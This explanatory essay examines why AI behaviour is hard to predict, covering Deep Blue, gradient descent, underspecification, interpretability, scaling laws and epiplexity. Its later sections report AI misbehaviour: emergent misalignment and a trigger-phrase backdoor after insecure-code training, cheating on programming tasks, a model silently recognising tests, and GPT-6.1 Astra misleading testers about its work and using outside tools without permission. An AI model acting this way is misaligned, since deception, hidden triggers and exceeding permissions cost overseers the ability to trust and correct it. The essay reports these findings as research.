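The spectator's position is known more generally as Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who found that he couldn't write convincingly about a character far more intelligent than himself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* defines it as becoming surer that a program will win, but less sure of its next move, as the program grows more powerful. The article explains that the moves become unpredictable because anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves.

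This holds only in domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can work out the best moves, so a supercomputer can't play any better. It also holds only within the domain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice can't imagine everything a powerful chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over.

Knowing that a chess program is good isn't enough to predict whether it will win. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet two computer scientists $1,000 that no program would defeat him within ten years. *Chess and Informatics*, a history of computer chess, records that he won his match in 1978 by 4.5 points to 1.5, losing one game. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and beat him by only 3.5–2.5 the following year, a few years after he had declared that no computer would ever beat him. Throughout this period,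 programmers could predict that their programs would play to win, but whether they succeeded depended on the opponent, and even experts misjudged it.

The prediction also depends on knowing the program's goal. If someone reversed the sign of every score in Deep Blue's formula, the program would search just as deeply, but for positions that are bad for it, and the search would help it lose. A spectator who knew how deeply it searched but didn't know about the change would wrongly expect it to win. Deep Blue's programmers could rule this out because they had written the formula and could read it.

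People who run a search can be wrong about its goal even when they set it themselves, as happened to the researchers who evolved a sorting program. A trained model's goals are harder to know, because it may have some that nobody wrote down.

Deep Blue is in one respect a better example for the continuity argument than a hash function. A critic can object that a hash function's unpredictability isn't what worries people about AI. Many people worry about machines that pursue aims by means their makers can't foresee, and Deep Blue did this on a chessboard in 1997. Its skill was also what Bostrom and Yudkowsky call "deliberately programmed", since people wrote its search procedure and its formula. So even when a program isn't a trained neural network, its makers may be unable to predict its moves yet reasonably expect them to be good. Deep Blue's makers could, however, read its goal in the code,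 which the makers of a trained model may be unable to do.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, is unpredictable. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" each step an intelligent system will take to pursue its goals, even when we know those goals. His proof is that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which is impossible by definition.

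If the argument is sound, it shows only that nobody can predict every decision. A beginner who knows the rules of chess can predict the strongest program's move when its king is in check and only one move is legal. Yampolskiy's words "precisely and consistently" allow for this, and he accepts that people can make statistical predictions that are better than guessing. He also reports work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some computationally irreducible processes become predictable when one looks only at their large-scale patterns.

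The step from predicting a program's decisions to being as smart as the program is less secure. Arbital says that a person who writes a superhuman chess program gives up predicting its moves "without machine aid", but Yampolskiy's proof has no such qualification. A programmer who is bad at chess could often find out the program's next move in advance by running a second copy. A commenter on Arbital asked whether someone could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle they could, but three minutes of Deep Blue's search covered about 36 billion positions, which would take a person about 68,000 years at one position a minute without sleep. The person would predict the move correctly, but this wouldn't make them a better player. To save the proof, Yampolskiy would have to rule out such aids or count speed as part of being smart. Either way, the conclusion would be about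 what people can work out unaided in a reasonable time.

With that restriction the conclusion is plausible, but it isn't specific to modern AI. Yampolskiy gives Deep Blue, AlphaZero and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson as examples of systems whose developers didn't know what they would do at every turn. His reasoning treats Deep Blue, a hand-written program, the same way as AlphaZero, a trained network.

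Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", though people can still make AI safer. That impossibility doesn't follow from the proof, because safety depends on property prediction, like predicting that quicksort will return a sorted list. A chess programmer who makes the program check every move against the rules before playing it can guarantee that all its moves will be legal without being able to predict any of them.

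Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe the same possibility for a general AI. Even if its programmers did everything right, its particular actions might be unpredictable "apart from its safety". They admit that this would put the programmers in the awkward position of an engineer who promises that an aeroplane's design is very safe but has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. To support that promise, the programmers would have to verify what the system was trying to do, since they couldn't check everything it might do.

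Yampolskiy may be right for a different reason. The rules of chess define legal moves exactly, so a short program can check whether a move is legal. Nobody has defined harm to people that exactly, so even if we could predict a system's actions perfectly, someone would still have to judge which were safe.

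## What training changes

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the code, whereas a training procedure sets the weights of a modern model. People who think this makes modern AI different in kind usually give one of three reasons: nobody specified what the model should do, nobody can reliably find and repair its faults, or nobody can predict what it will be like before training it.

### One step of training

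The one-weight network described earlier learned to return 6 for the input 2 by repeatedly adding a fifth of the shortfall to its weight. That rule is a simple case of gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern networks. Developers first choose a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong an output is. If the network multiplies an input x by a weight w and should return y, a common choice is

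L = (wx − y)².

The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as the weight rises. Here it is 2x(wx − y). The training procedure moves the weight the other way, by an amount proportional to the slope:

new w = w − ε · 2x(wx − y).

The developers also choose ε, a small number called the learning rate. When w is 1, x is 2 and y is 6, the slope is 2 · 2 · (2 − 6) = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the loss falls from 16 to 5.76. Each step removes 40% of the weight's remaining error, so after n steps the weight is exactly 3 − 2 · 0.6ⁿ. Anyone can calculate this without running the training. With a learning rate of 0.3, each step would overshoot by more than the last and the weight would never settle.

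The same rule works for any number of weights, but the slope for one weight can then depend on the others. If a network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, the slope for u is 2vx(uvx − y), which contains v. Changing u therefore changes the next step for v, and changing v changes the next step for u. Stein and Raidl (2026) call this feedback in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. A model with 100 billion weights has 100 billion slopes at every step, and each can depend on all the current weights.

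The rule itself is transparent. Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that students in a first machine learning course often have to program it themselves.

### A score in place of a specification

Training lowers the loss on a set of examples, and several quite different networks may do equally well on them. For example, a tiny network for recognising cows might have two inputs. The first is 1 if a picture contains the shape of a cow, the second is 1 if it contains grass, and each is 0 otherwise. The network multiplies these inputs by the weights a and b and adds the results. It should return 1 for a cow and 0 otherwise. In the training pictures, every cow stands on grass, and the pictures without cows have no grass.

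Any weights a and b that add up to 1 give a perfect score, so a grass detector can score as well as the cow detector the developer wanted. Since the two inputs are always equal in training, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. If a and b start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. Given a picture of a cow on a beach, the first network returns 0.7 and the second 0.3, so with a threshold of 0.5 only the first detects the cow.

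This problem is called underspecification. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that it prevents good results on the training data and on standard tests from showing how a network will behave elsewhere. Real networks do learn to rely on irrelevant cues. Ratti explains that a network may sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information that somebody left in the image. In older methods, a psychiatrist might choose what to measure in a brain scan, such as the thickness of the cortex, and colleagues could dispute the choice. A deep network constructs its own quantities during training, and researchers may be unable to tell whether those quantities make medical sense.

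The first stage of training a language model scores the probability it gives to the next token in existing text. Later stages score whole replies, using human preferences or automatic checks. Companies also publish general descriptions of how they want their models to behave, but these don't specify the correct reply to each request, and training follows them only approximately.

Much ordinary software has no full specification either. No document lists the ten pages a search engine should return for "comfortable shoes", and nobody explicitly knew the rules of the government systems that Weizenbaum described. Some trained networks do have a specification. Designers of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft had a table of advice that took up about two gigabytes, and they trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program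 to prove statements about some of these networks, such as what advice they give whenever an approaching aircraft is distant and much slower. The proofs cover every input in the stated range.

Training doesn't rule out a specification. Developers often train a program because they can't write a specification for it, and a hand-written chatbot would have lacked one too. But even if nobody can fully specify a search engine, a programmer can specify some of its parts, such as the routine that sorts pages by score, and test them separately. The weights of a language model don't come divided into parts with stated purposes.

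Duede and Davey make a similar point about Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1977 proof that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map. The proof relied on a computer to check 1,834 cases, which took more than a month. Nobody could read all the steps, but Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which case the computer was working on and what it was doing.

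Duede and Davey then imagine a network that learns to recognise colourable cases from examples. It makes no mistakes in testing, and it classifies all 1,834 cases as colourable. Its users could say which case it was processing, but not how it was deciding. They would be relying on its good track record, which Duede and Davey argue is not mathematical knowledge. They propose having the network write out a proof and letting an ordinary program check it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude passed computer checks of this kind in November 2026. The remedy works because a proof has an exact standard of correctness, which most requests to a chatbot lack.

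### Repairing a fault

Programmers can usually repair ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines, but a trained model's bad behaviour usually comes from weights that training derived from data, rather than from a mistaken line of code. There is far too much of this data to inspect. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models, contains about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 85,000 years to finish it. A habit may also come from the combined effect of millions of pages rather than from any single page.

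Developers therefore tend to repair a model by training it further on examples of what they want. This can disturb behaviour that was already right. For example, the cow network with the weights 0.3 and 0.7 fails to recognise a cow on a beach. If its developer trains it on that picture alone, the first weight rises to 1, but the second stays at 0.7 because the grass input is 0. The network now recognises the cow on the beach, but it returns 1.7 instead of 1 for a cow on grass, and still returns 0.7 instead of 0 for an empty field. Training on all three pictures together brings the weights to 1 and 0, which give the correct output for each picture.

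The developer of the cow network can be sure the repair worked because the network has only four possible inputs. Developers of a language model can confirm a repair only for the requests they try, so somebody may later find a wording that brings the fault back.

Critics can fairly reply that this contrast overstates how predictable ordinary software is. In 1967, Minsky was already describing programmers who patched their code and hoped it would work. Old bugs return often enough that programmers keep tests to catch them. A fault that depends on the timing of messages between several computers may disappear whenever someone tries to study it.

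The contrast also understates what people can do with models. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted a statistical method, influence functions, to estimate how a network's output would change if one training example were missing. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied a version of the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. Kevin Meng and colleagues showed in 2022 that they could change a fact in a language model directly. For example, they adjusted one layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Developers can always put ordinary code around a model, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs.

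These methods are less dependable than editing a line of code. Influence functions give only estimates, and in 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that direct edits often fail to carry over to other facts that follow from the changed one. For example, a model edited to place a tower in a different city may still name the old country. A programmer may take months to find a bug in ordinary software, but can then usually explain why the repair works and what else it will affect. Developers who change a trained model often have to discover the side effects by testing.

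### Why nobody can foresee the course of training

Stein and Raidl distinguish two kinds of opacity. One concerns the trained model, whose users don't know which patterns it relies on. The other, learning opacity, concerns how the weights change during training. Researchers have the exact update rule, data and starting values, and they can save every weight after every step. Stein and Raidl argue that researchers still often can't foresee even the broad course of training, such as whether it will succeed, without running it.

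This is consistent with Duede and Davey's claim that the training procedure is transparent, because a person can understand a procedure without being able to predict its result. For example, anyone can understand the rule x → 4x(1 − x) and still be unable to say what x will be after forty steps.

Stein and Raidl's first evidence concerns the starting weights, which developers usually draw at random from a distribution. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio found that changing only the distribution's width could change a network's error rate on new examples by up to about 12 percentage points. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues trained the same deep network from two distributions of different widths, and only one version learned.

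But He and colleagues could explain this failure. Their network replaced negative values with zero at every layer, which on average removes half of the signal's power. Under the older scheme, the typical size of the numbers shrank by a factor of √2 at each layer, so after 30 layers they were about 33,000 times too small. Drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution made up for the loss. A page of algebra was enough to remove this seemingly mysterious sensitivity. This counts against Stein and Raidl's suggestion that some of the opacity may be irreducible, although they are right that few such principles exist and that choosing starting weights is often guesswork.

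Changes to the training data provide stronger evidence. Koh and Liang altered one training image too slightly for people to notice. Stein and Raidl report that the network trained with the altered image gave different answers for 16 of 30 test images. The order of the data matters too. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with easy cases such as squares and circles. How well it did on new shapes depended on when they switched to harder cases.

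The one-weight network had a formula, 3 − 2 · 0.6ⁿ, that gave the result of any step without calculating the earlier ones. Nobody has a comparably useful formula for a realistic network, and Stein and Raidl think feedback among the weights may be the reason. Researchers therefore have to run experiments and generalise from them, and some of their published findings have failed to replicate.

Learning opacity on its own is not new, since Rule 30 and the weather models also follow known rules with no known shortcut to their results. But rather than familiar quantities such as temperatures and wind speeds, training produces another program, and somebody then has to work out what that program does. Thompson's evolved circuit also needed this kind of analysis.

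### What interpretability can do now

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks. Its most ambitious form tries to reverse-engineer a network by breaking it into understandable components and describing how they work together. Two leading groups have moved away from that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in December 2025, describes their turn from reverse-engineering to problems on which they could make measurable progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and it now favours work that can help with safety within 18 months.

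The Anthropic team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one method. As a language model computes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers train one network to describe an activation in ordinary text and a second to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the better the pair scores. The second network could not rebuild them from a description that left out everything important.

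Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used this method and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, but its replies didn't mention this. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. In another test, automated agents had to work out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the translations did better than those without.

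Interpretability tools matter more as models write out less of their reasoning. Language models often write out reasoning before they answer, and people can monitor it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic's team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including some where models attacked real computer systems.

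Researchers can therefore see some of what happens inside a trained model. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, though Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also differ from those of an ordinary programmer, who can stop a program, read the exact value of a variable called "price" and know what it stands for. The translations come from another trained network, and because nothing in its training directly rewards it for being truthful, users need evidence that it is reliable too.

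### Predicting the average

Developers can't calculate how each weight will change, but they can often predict how well training will go overall. For a language model the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that this loss falls smoothly as developers use more weights, more data and more computing power. Formulas that describe the fall are called scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in 2022:

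L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. Doubling the weights cuts the second term by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by about 18%.

DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training data. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99. With about the same amount of computing, DeepMind could train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a lower loss of 1.94. DeepMind trained this smaller model, called Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on most tests.

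This is a property prediction, and developers stake large sums on such predictions before training starts. It has a weaker basis than the formula for a Bloom filter's false warnings, because that formula follows from the filter's design, while Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a curve to experimental results. Researchers at Epoch AI reanalysed those results in 2024, found that the published constants didn't fit them well, and proposed different ones.

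Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare developers to chemical engineers, who control ingredients and conditions to get a particular product. Scaling laws let developers aim for a particular loss, but developers still don't know in advance what properties and abilities the resulting model will have.

One reason is that a large change in a rare case barely moves the average. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication problem, and a larger model raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by 6.8, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000068. That is about 1/8,000 of the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, too small for anyone to detect the new ability from the average.

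### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected dozens of tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion weights. The researchers called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

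Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only when all ten are right, a model that gets each token right 70% of the time will score about 3%. At 90% per token it scores 35%, and at 98% it scores 82%. The score seems to jump even though the model's accuracy per token improves steadily. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for near misses. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jump mostly disappeared.

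Their explanation removed much of the mystery but didn't solve the practical problem. A sum with nine of its ten digits right is no use to a customer who needs the correct answer. Developers who want to know when a model will become useful or dangerous at some task still need to forecast the score that jumps.

Attempts to predict a model's performance before training it have had mixed success. According to its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI forecast the model's loss well using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its success on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on a test of judging past decisions by the information available at the time, on which earlier models had done worse as they got larger.

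Akshita Bhagia and colleagues later forecast scores on particular tasks in two stages. They used small models to predict the loss on a task's correct answers, then converted that loss into a score. Training the small models took about 1% of the compute used for the two large models whose scores were being forecast. On four multiple-choice tests the forecasts were within two percentage points, but on four others they missed by an average of 6.9 points. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on many tasks and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes, such as measuring the loss on different text, could completely alter the pattern. Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple were more optimistic at the end of that year. They predicted scores directly from the amount of training, which gave better forecasts than the two-stage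 method on several popular tests, for models of up to 17 billion weights.

The research organisation METR has looked for a trend across models from different companies by measuring the length of task that each model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. In March 2025 METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its revised estimate in January 2026 put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. Over two years, the length would grow about elevenfold at the slower rate and nearly fiftyfold at the faster one. The direction was predictable, but a planner who relied on the older trend would have badly underestimated the growth.

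All these methods also need someone to choose the task first. They can't forecast behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

### An unexpected result of training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues found such behaviour by accident and published their findings in February 2025. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. As intended, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

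The researchers then asked the retrained GPT-4o eight open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned, including some that praised Nazi leaders or recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers had picked these eight questions partly because the results were striking. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

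A control model trained on 6,000 examples of secure code showed no such effect, so extra training on code was not enough to cause it. Another control model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for that code for a computer-security class. It also gave almost no misaligned answers. Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from the requests, which made the same reply helpful in one case and harmful to an unsuspecting user in the other. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger phrase. Without the phrase, its misaligned answers fell below 0.1%, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have judged the model safe.

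Hardly anyone seems to have foreseen this. Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising.

Within months, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in the misaligned models. The pattern was associated with morally dubious characters in the original training text. Strengthening it artificially in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. The researchers also repaired a misaligned model by training it further on a few hundred good examples. On this account, the model had already learned most of what it knew about malice from people's writing, and training on insecure code made it much more likely to write like a malicious person.

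This doesn't explain why training didn't produce a model that was malicious only about code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained a narrowly misaligned model on bad medical advice, but only by adding a penalty for changes in its behaviour on other subjects. The broadly misaligned version was easier to reach through training and less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

A theory that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe, called singular learning theory, suggests why a broad habit can win. It concerns an idealised learner that assigns probabilities to all possible weights. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner prefers whichever solution has the lower value of

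n · ℓ + λ ln n,

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures how complex it is. Take two invented solutions, a simple one with a loss of 0.11 and a complexity of 5, and an accurate one with a loss of 0.10 and a complexity of 50. The learner prefers the simple one until it has seen about 48,600 examples, even though the other fits better from the start. "Be malicious" may be simpler in this sense than "be malicious about code and helpful about everything else". Gradient descent isn't this idealised learner, though, and nobody has measured the two complexities for GPT-4o.

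The explanations have already helped researchers reduce misalignment. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned more broadly. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. The security-class control had pointed to the same remedy. Researchers can learn to predict training effects that once surprised them, though in this case they had to see the effect first.

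Changing one part of an ordinary program can also cause errors in a distant part, usually because the two share code or data, which a programmer can look for. But it would be very odd if adding security flaws to a payroll program made its help pages praise dictators. A language model uses the same weights for every subject, so its developers have no comparable reason to expect a change to affect only one subject.

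### How OpenAI found out what GPT-6.1 Astra was like

OpenAI had a similar experience with a much larger model in September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. People expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

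Internal tests at OpenAI found that a new model didn't follow instructions closely enough. It also showed "higher levels of deception", giving misleading accounts of what it had and hadn't done during a task. In some tests it used outside tools and services and went beyond its assignment without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

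Software companies have always tested products before release and sometimes cancelled them, so the cancellation alone doesn't distinguish AI. OpenAI deserves some credit, since its tests worked. But nobody at the company had written an instruction to mislead users or exceed an assignment. Its developers had chosen the data and the scores, and they learned how honest the model was by giving it tasks and checking what it did. If a payroll program opened files without permission, it would contain code for opening them, which its programmers could find and remove. Gangwar reports that OpenAI would instead concentrate on the safety of future models.

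## Whether a neural network behaves like a hash function

OpenAI had to test GPT-6.1 Astra to find out how honest it was. Similarly, the quickest known way to find the SHA-256 value of a new input is to compute it. If a trained network's behaviour is as patternless as a hash function's, the hash function is a very good example for the continuity argument, and developers can't hope for much better than testing. But the behaviour might instead have a pattern that people haven't yet learned to use.

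### What a learner with limited computing can find

The usual measures of information don't separate these cases. They assign more information to a page of random letters than to a page of a novel, because the random page is harder to compress, even though there is nothing to learn from it. Finzi and colleagues therefore divide the information in data into two parts: epiplexity, the structure that a learner can extract, and time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that learner. The division depends on how much computation the learner can do.

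To define them, the researchers consider every program P that runs within a time limit T and gives a probability for each possible set of data. Someone who used P to compress the data would have to write down the program, which takes |P| bits, and then about log₂(1/P(x)) more bits to pick out the actual data x. Let P* be the program that makes the average total as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

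where X is the source of the data and E means the average over everything it might produce. The epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H are the two parts of that smallest total:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))].

Suppose the data are a million bits long and there are only three possible programs. A 100-bit program captures no patterns and leaves all 1,000,000 bits to specify, for a total of 1,000,100 bits. A 50,000-bit program captures many patterns and leaves 600,000 bits, for a total of 650,000. A 200,000-bit program captures a few more and leaves 550,000 bits, for a total of 750,000. The 50,000-bit program gives the smallest total, so the epiplexity is its length, 50,000 bits, and the time-bounded entropy is the 600,000 bits it leaves to specify.

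The output of a pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity. A 256-bit seed and the generator's short program can describe a million bits of output, but Finzi and colleagues prove that this short description doesn't help a learner whose running time grows no faster than some power of the seed's length. For that learner, the output's time-bounded entropy is almost the full million bits, and its epiplexity is hardly more than a constant.

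Very short programs can produce either kind of data. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 black and white cells after 48 steps under one of three rules. Under Rule 15, each new cell is the opposite of the one to its upper left, so 48 steps just shift the pattern along the row. The models learned this quickly and then had nothing left to learn. Under Rule 30, Wolfram's candidate for an irreducible process, they made no progress. The data had maximum time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity.

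Under Rule 54, a cell changes colour if at least one of its neighbours is black. This produces small shapes that travel along the row and collide. The models kept improving as they used more computing power, and Rule 54 had the highest epiplexity of the three. In a further experiment, models with limited computing power seemed to learn more and more about how the shapes behave. Above a certain amount of computing power, a model that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, probably because it could apply the rule 48 times. The epiplexity then fell abruptly. The amount of structure in the data therefore depends on how much computing power the model has.

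The researchers estimate epiplexity from how a network's loss falls during training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loss starts at 8 bits per token and falls in a straight line to 3 over a million tokens. On average it is 2.5 bits per token above its final value, so the network has absorbed about 2.5 million bits of structure. On hash values the loss would never fall, and the estimate would be zero. This shortcut isn't rigorous, and its estimates were typically several times larger than those from a more rigorous method, though the two mostly agreed on which data had more structure.

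Finzi and colleagues used the careful method to compare web text, chess games and small pictures, with networks of up to 160 million weights. The pictures contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it, such as the exact values of the pixels, was random to the networks. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess, though even in text epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information. The theory is much weaker than these measurements. The researchers can prove only that some data have an epiplexity that grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the data's length.

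### Why structure can make testing harder

A language model's replies are probably not like hash values, although training on structured data doesn't guarantee that a network will be easy to predict. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher by training on tokens the teacher generated, whereas a student trained on SHA-256 values of random inputs would learn nothing. Small models that draft tokens for large ones also depend on regularities in the large models' output.

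A student model can match its teacher on nearly every token and still miss something the teacher does once in a million requests. Rare behaviour would be easier to study if a network's behaviour had no structure at all. A Bloom filter, for example, gives false warnings at about the same rate for any large set of harmless addresses, because hash values scatter like random draws.

A language model's failures cluster on certain inputs instead of scattering like this. The GPT-4o model with a trigger phrase, for example, misbehaved almost only after that phrase. A tester therefore can't assume that a failure rate measured on one set of requests holds for another. This clustering makes a network harder to test, unless somebody finds a way to read the structure behind it.

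### An outrageous coincidence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical methods of making AI safe, expects that such structure can always be described. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, although nobody has proved it. If the digit 3 turned out to make up 11% of them, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

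ARC turned this into a precise conjecture about circuits. A circuit passes a string of bits through layers of simple gates. It is reversible if different inputs to a gate always give different outputs, so that anyone with the circuit's output can work back to its input. The circuits in the conjecture take and return 3n bits. To make a random one, ARC suggests n² layers of gates. Each gate applies one of the 40,320 possible reversible rules to three bits, with both the rule and the bits chosen at random. Computer scientists conjecture that no fast test can tell such a circuit from a random shuffling of all possible strings.

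Among the inputs that end in n zeros, a hit is one whose output also ends in n zeros. If n is 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. Each has a 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of being a hit, so a random circuit should have about 1,024 hits. For any n, 2²ⁿ inputs each have a 2⁻ⁿ chance, so there should be about 2ⁿ hits. With n = 10, the chance that a random shuffling gives no hits is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

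Even so, some circuits have no hits. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, which is enough to explain why it has none. According to the conjecture, every circuit without hits has a fairly short explanation. More precisely, there is a fast checking program V that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation and accepts or rejects. V accepts some explanation for every circuit without hits, with a length that grows no faster than a power of the circuit's size, but accepts no explanation within that length for 99% of random circuits.

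An explanation in this sense can fall short of a proof. Suppose a 30-bit circuit leaves the first ten bits alone and scrambles the other twenty. Whether an input ending in ten zeros gives a hit then depends only on its middle ten bits. Those bits have 1,024 possible values, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving a hit, so about 37% of such circuits have no hits. In the rest, hits come in groups of 1,024, one for each value of the first ten bits. Knowing that the first ten bits don't matter makes a lack of hits unsurprising, without proving that there are none.

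If V had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists think this is false. ARC's weaker version is easier to believe, but the evidence for it is mostly the intuition behind Gowers's principle. ARC suspects that even if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove it.

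ARC sees a trained network as a coincidence that needs explaining, because it predicts its training text far better than a network with random weights would. Training explains how the weights came about, but ARC wants to know which features of the finished weights produce the low loss. ARC writes that if the conjecture is false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in this sense and change direction.

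### Networks that nobody has trained

Reversible circuits are not much like language models. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for neural networks that behave like random functions in the same way. They studied how strongly a network with random weights correlates its outputs for two different inputs. If the correlation is 1, the outputs match. If it is near 0, knowing one output barely helps in guessing the other, as with two hash values.

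The answer depends on the activation function, the simple rule that a network applies to each sum. Dunbar and Aaronson show that in very wide networks with weights of a suitable size, the correlation shrinks towards zero from layer to layer exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its output averages zero for inputs that follow the standard bell curve. Tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, meets this condition. ReLU, the common function that replaces negative values with zero, fails it because its output averages about 0.4, but meets it if the network subtracts that average each time.

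For two inputs with a correlation of 0.5, their formula gives these results:

| Further layers | ReLU | ReLU minus its average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

A deep random network with plain ReLU gives nearly the same output for every input, but a small change to the activation function makes the outputs almost independent. Even then, the network doesn't fully behave like a hash function. In the tanh networks that Dunbar and Aaronson study, opposite inputs always give exactly opposite outputs, which would disqualify a cryptographic hash function. The remaining dependence between outputs also shrinks more slowly than in random circuits.

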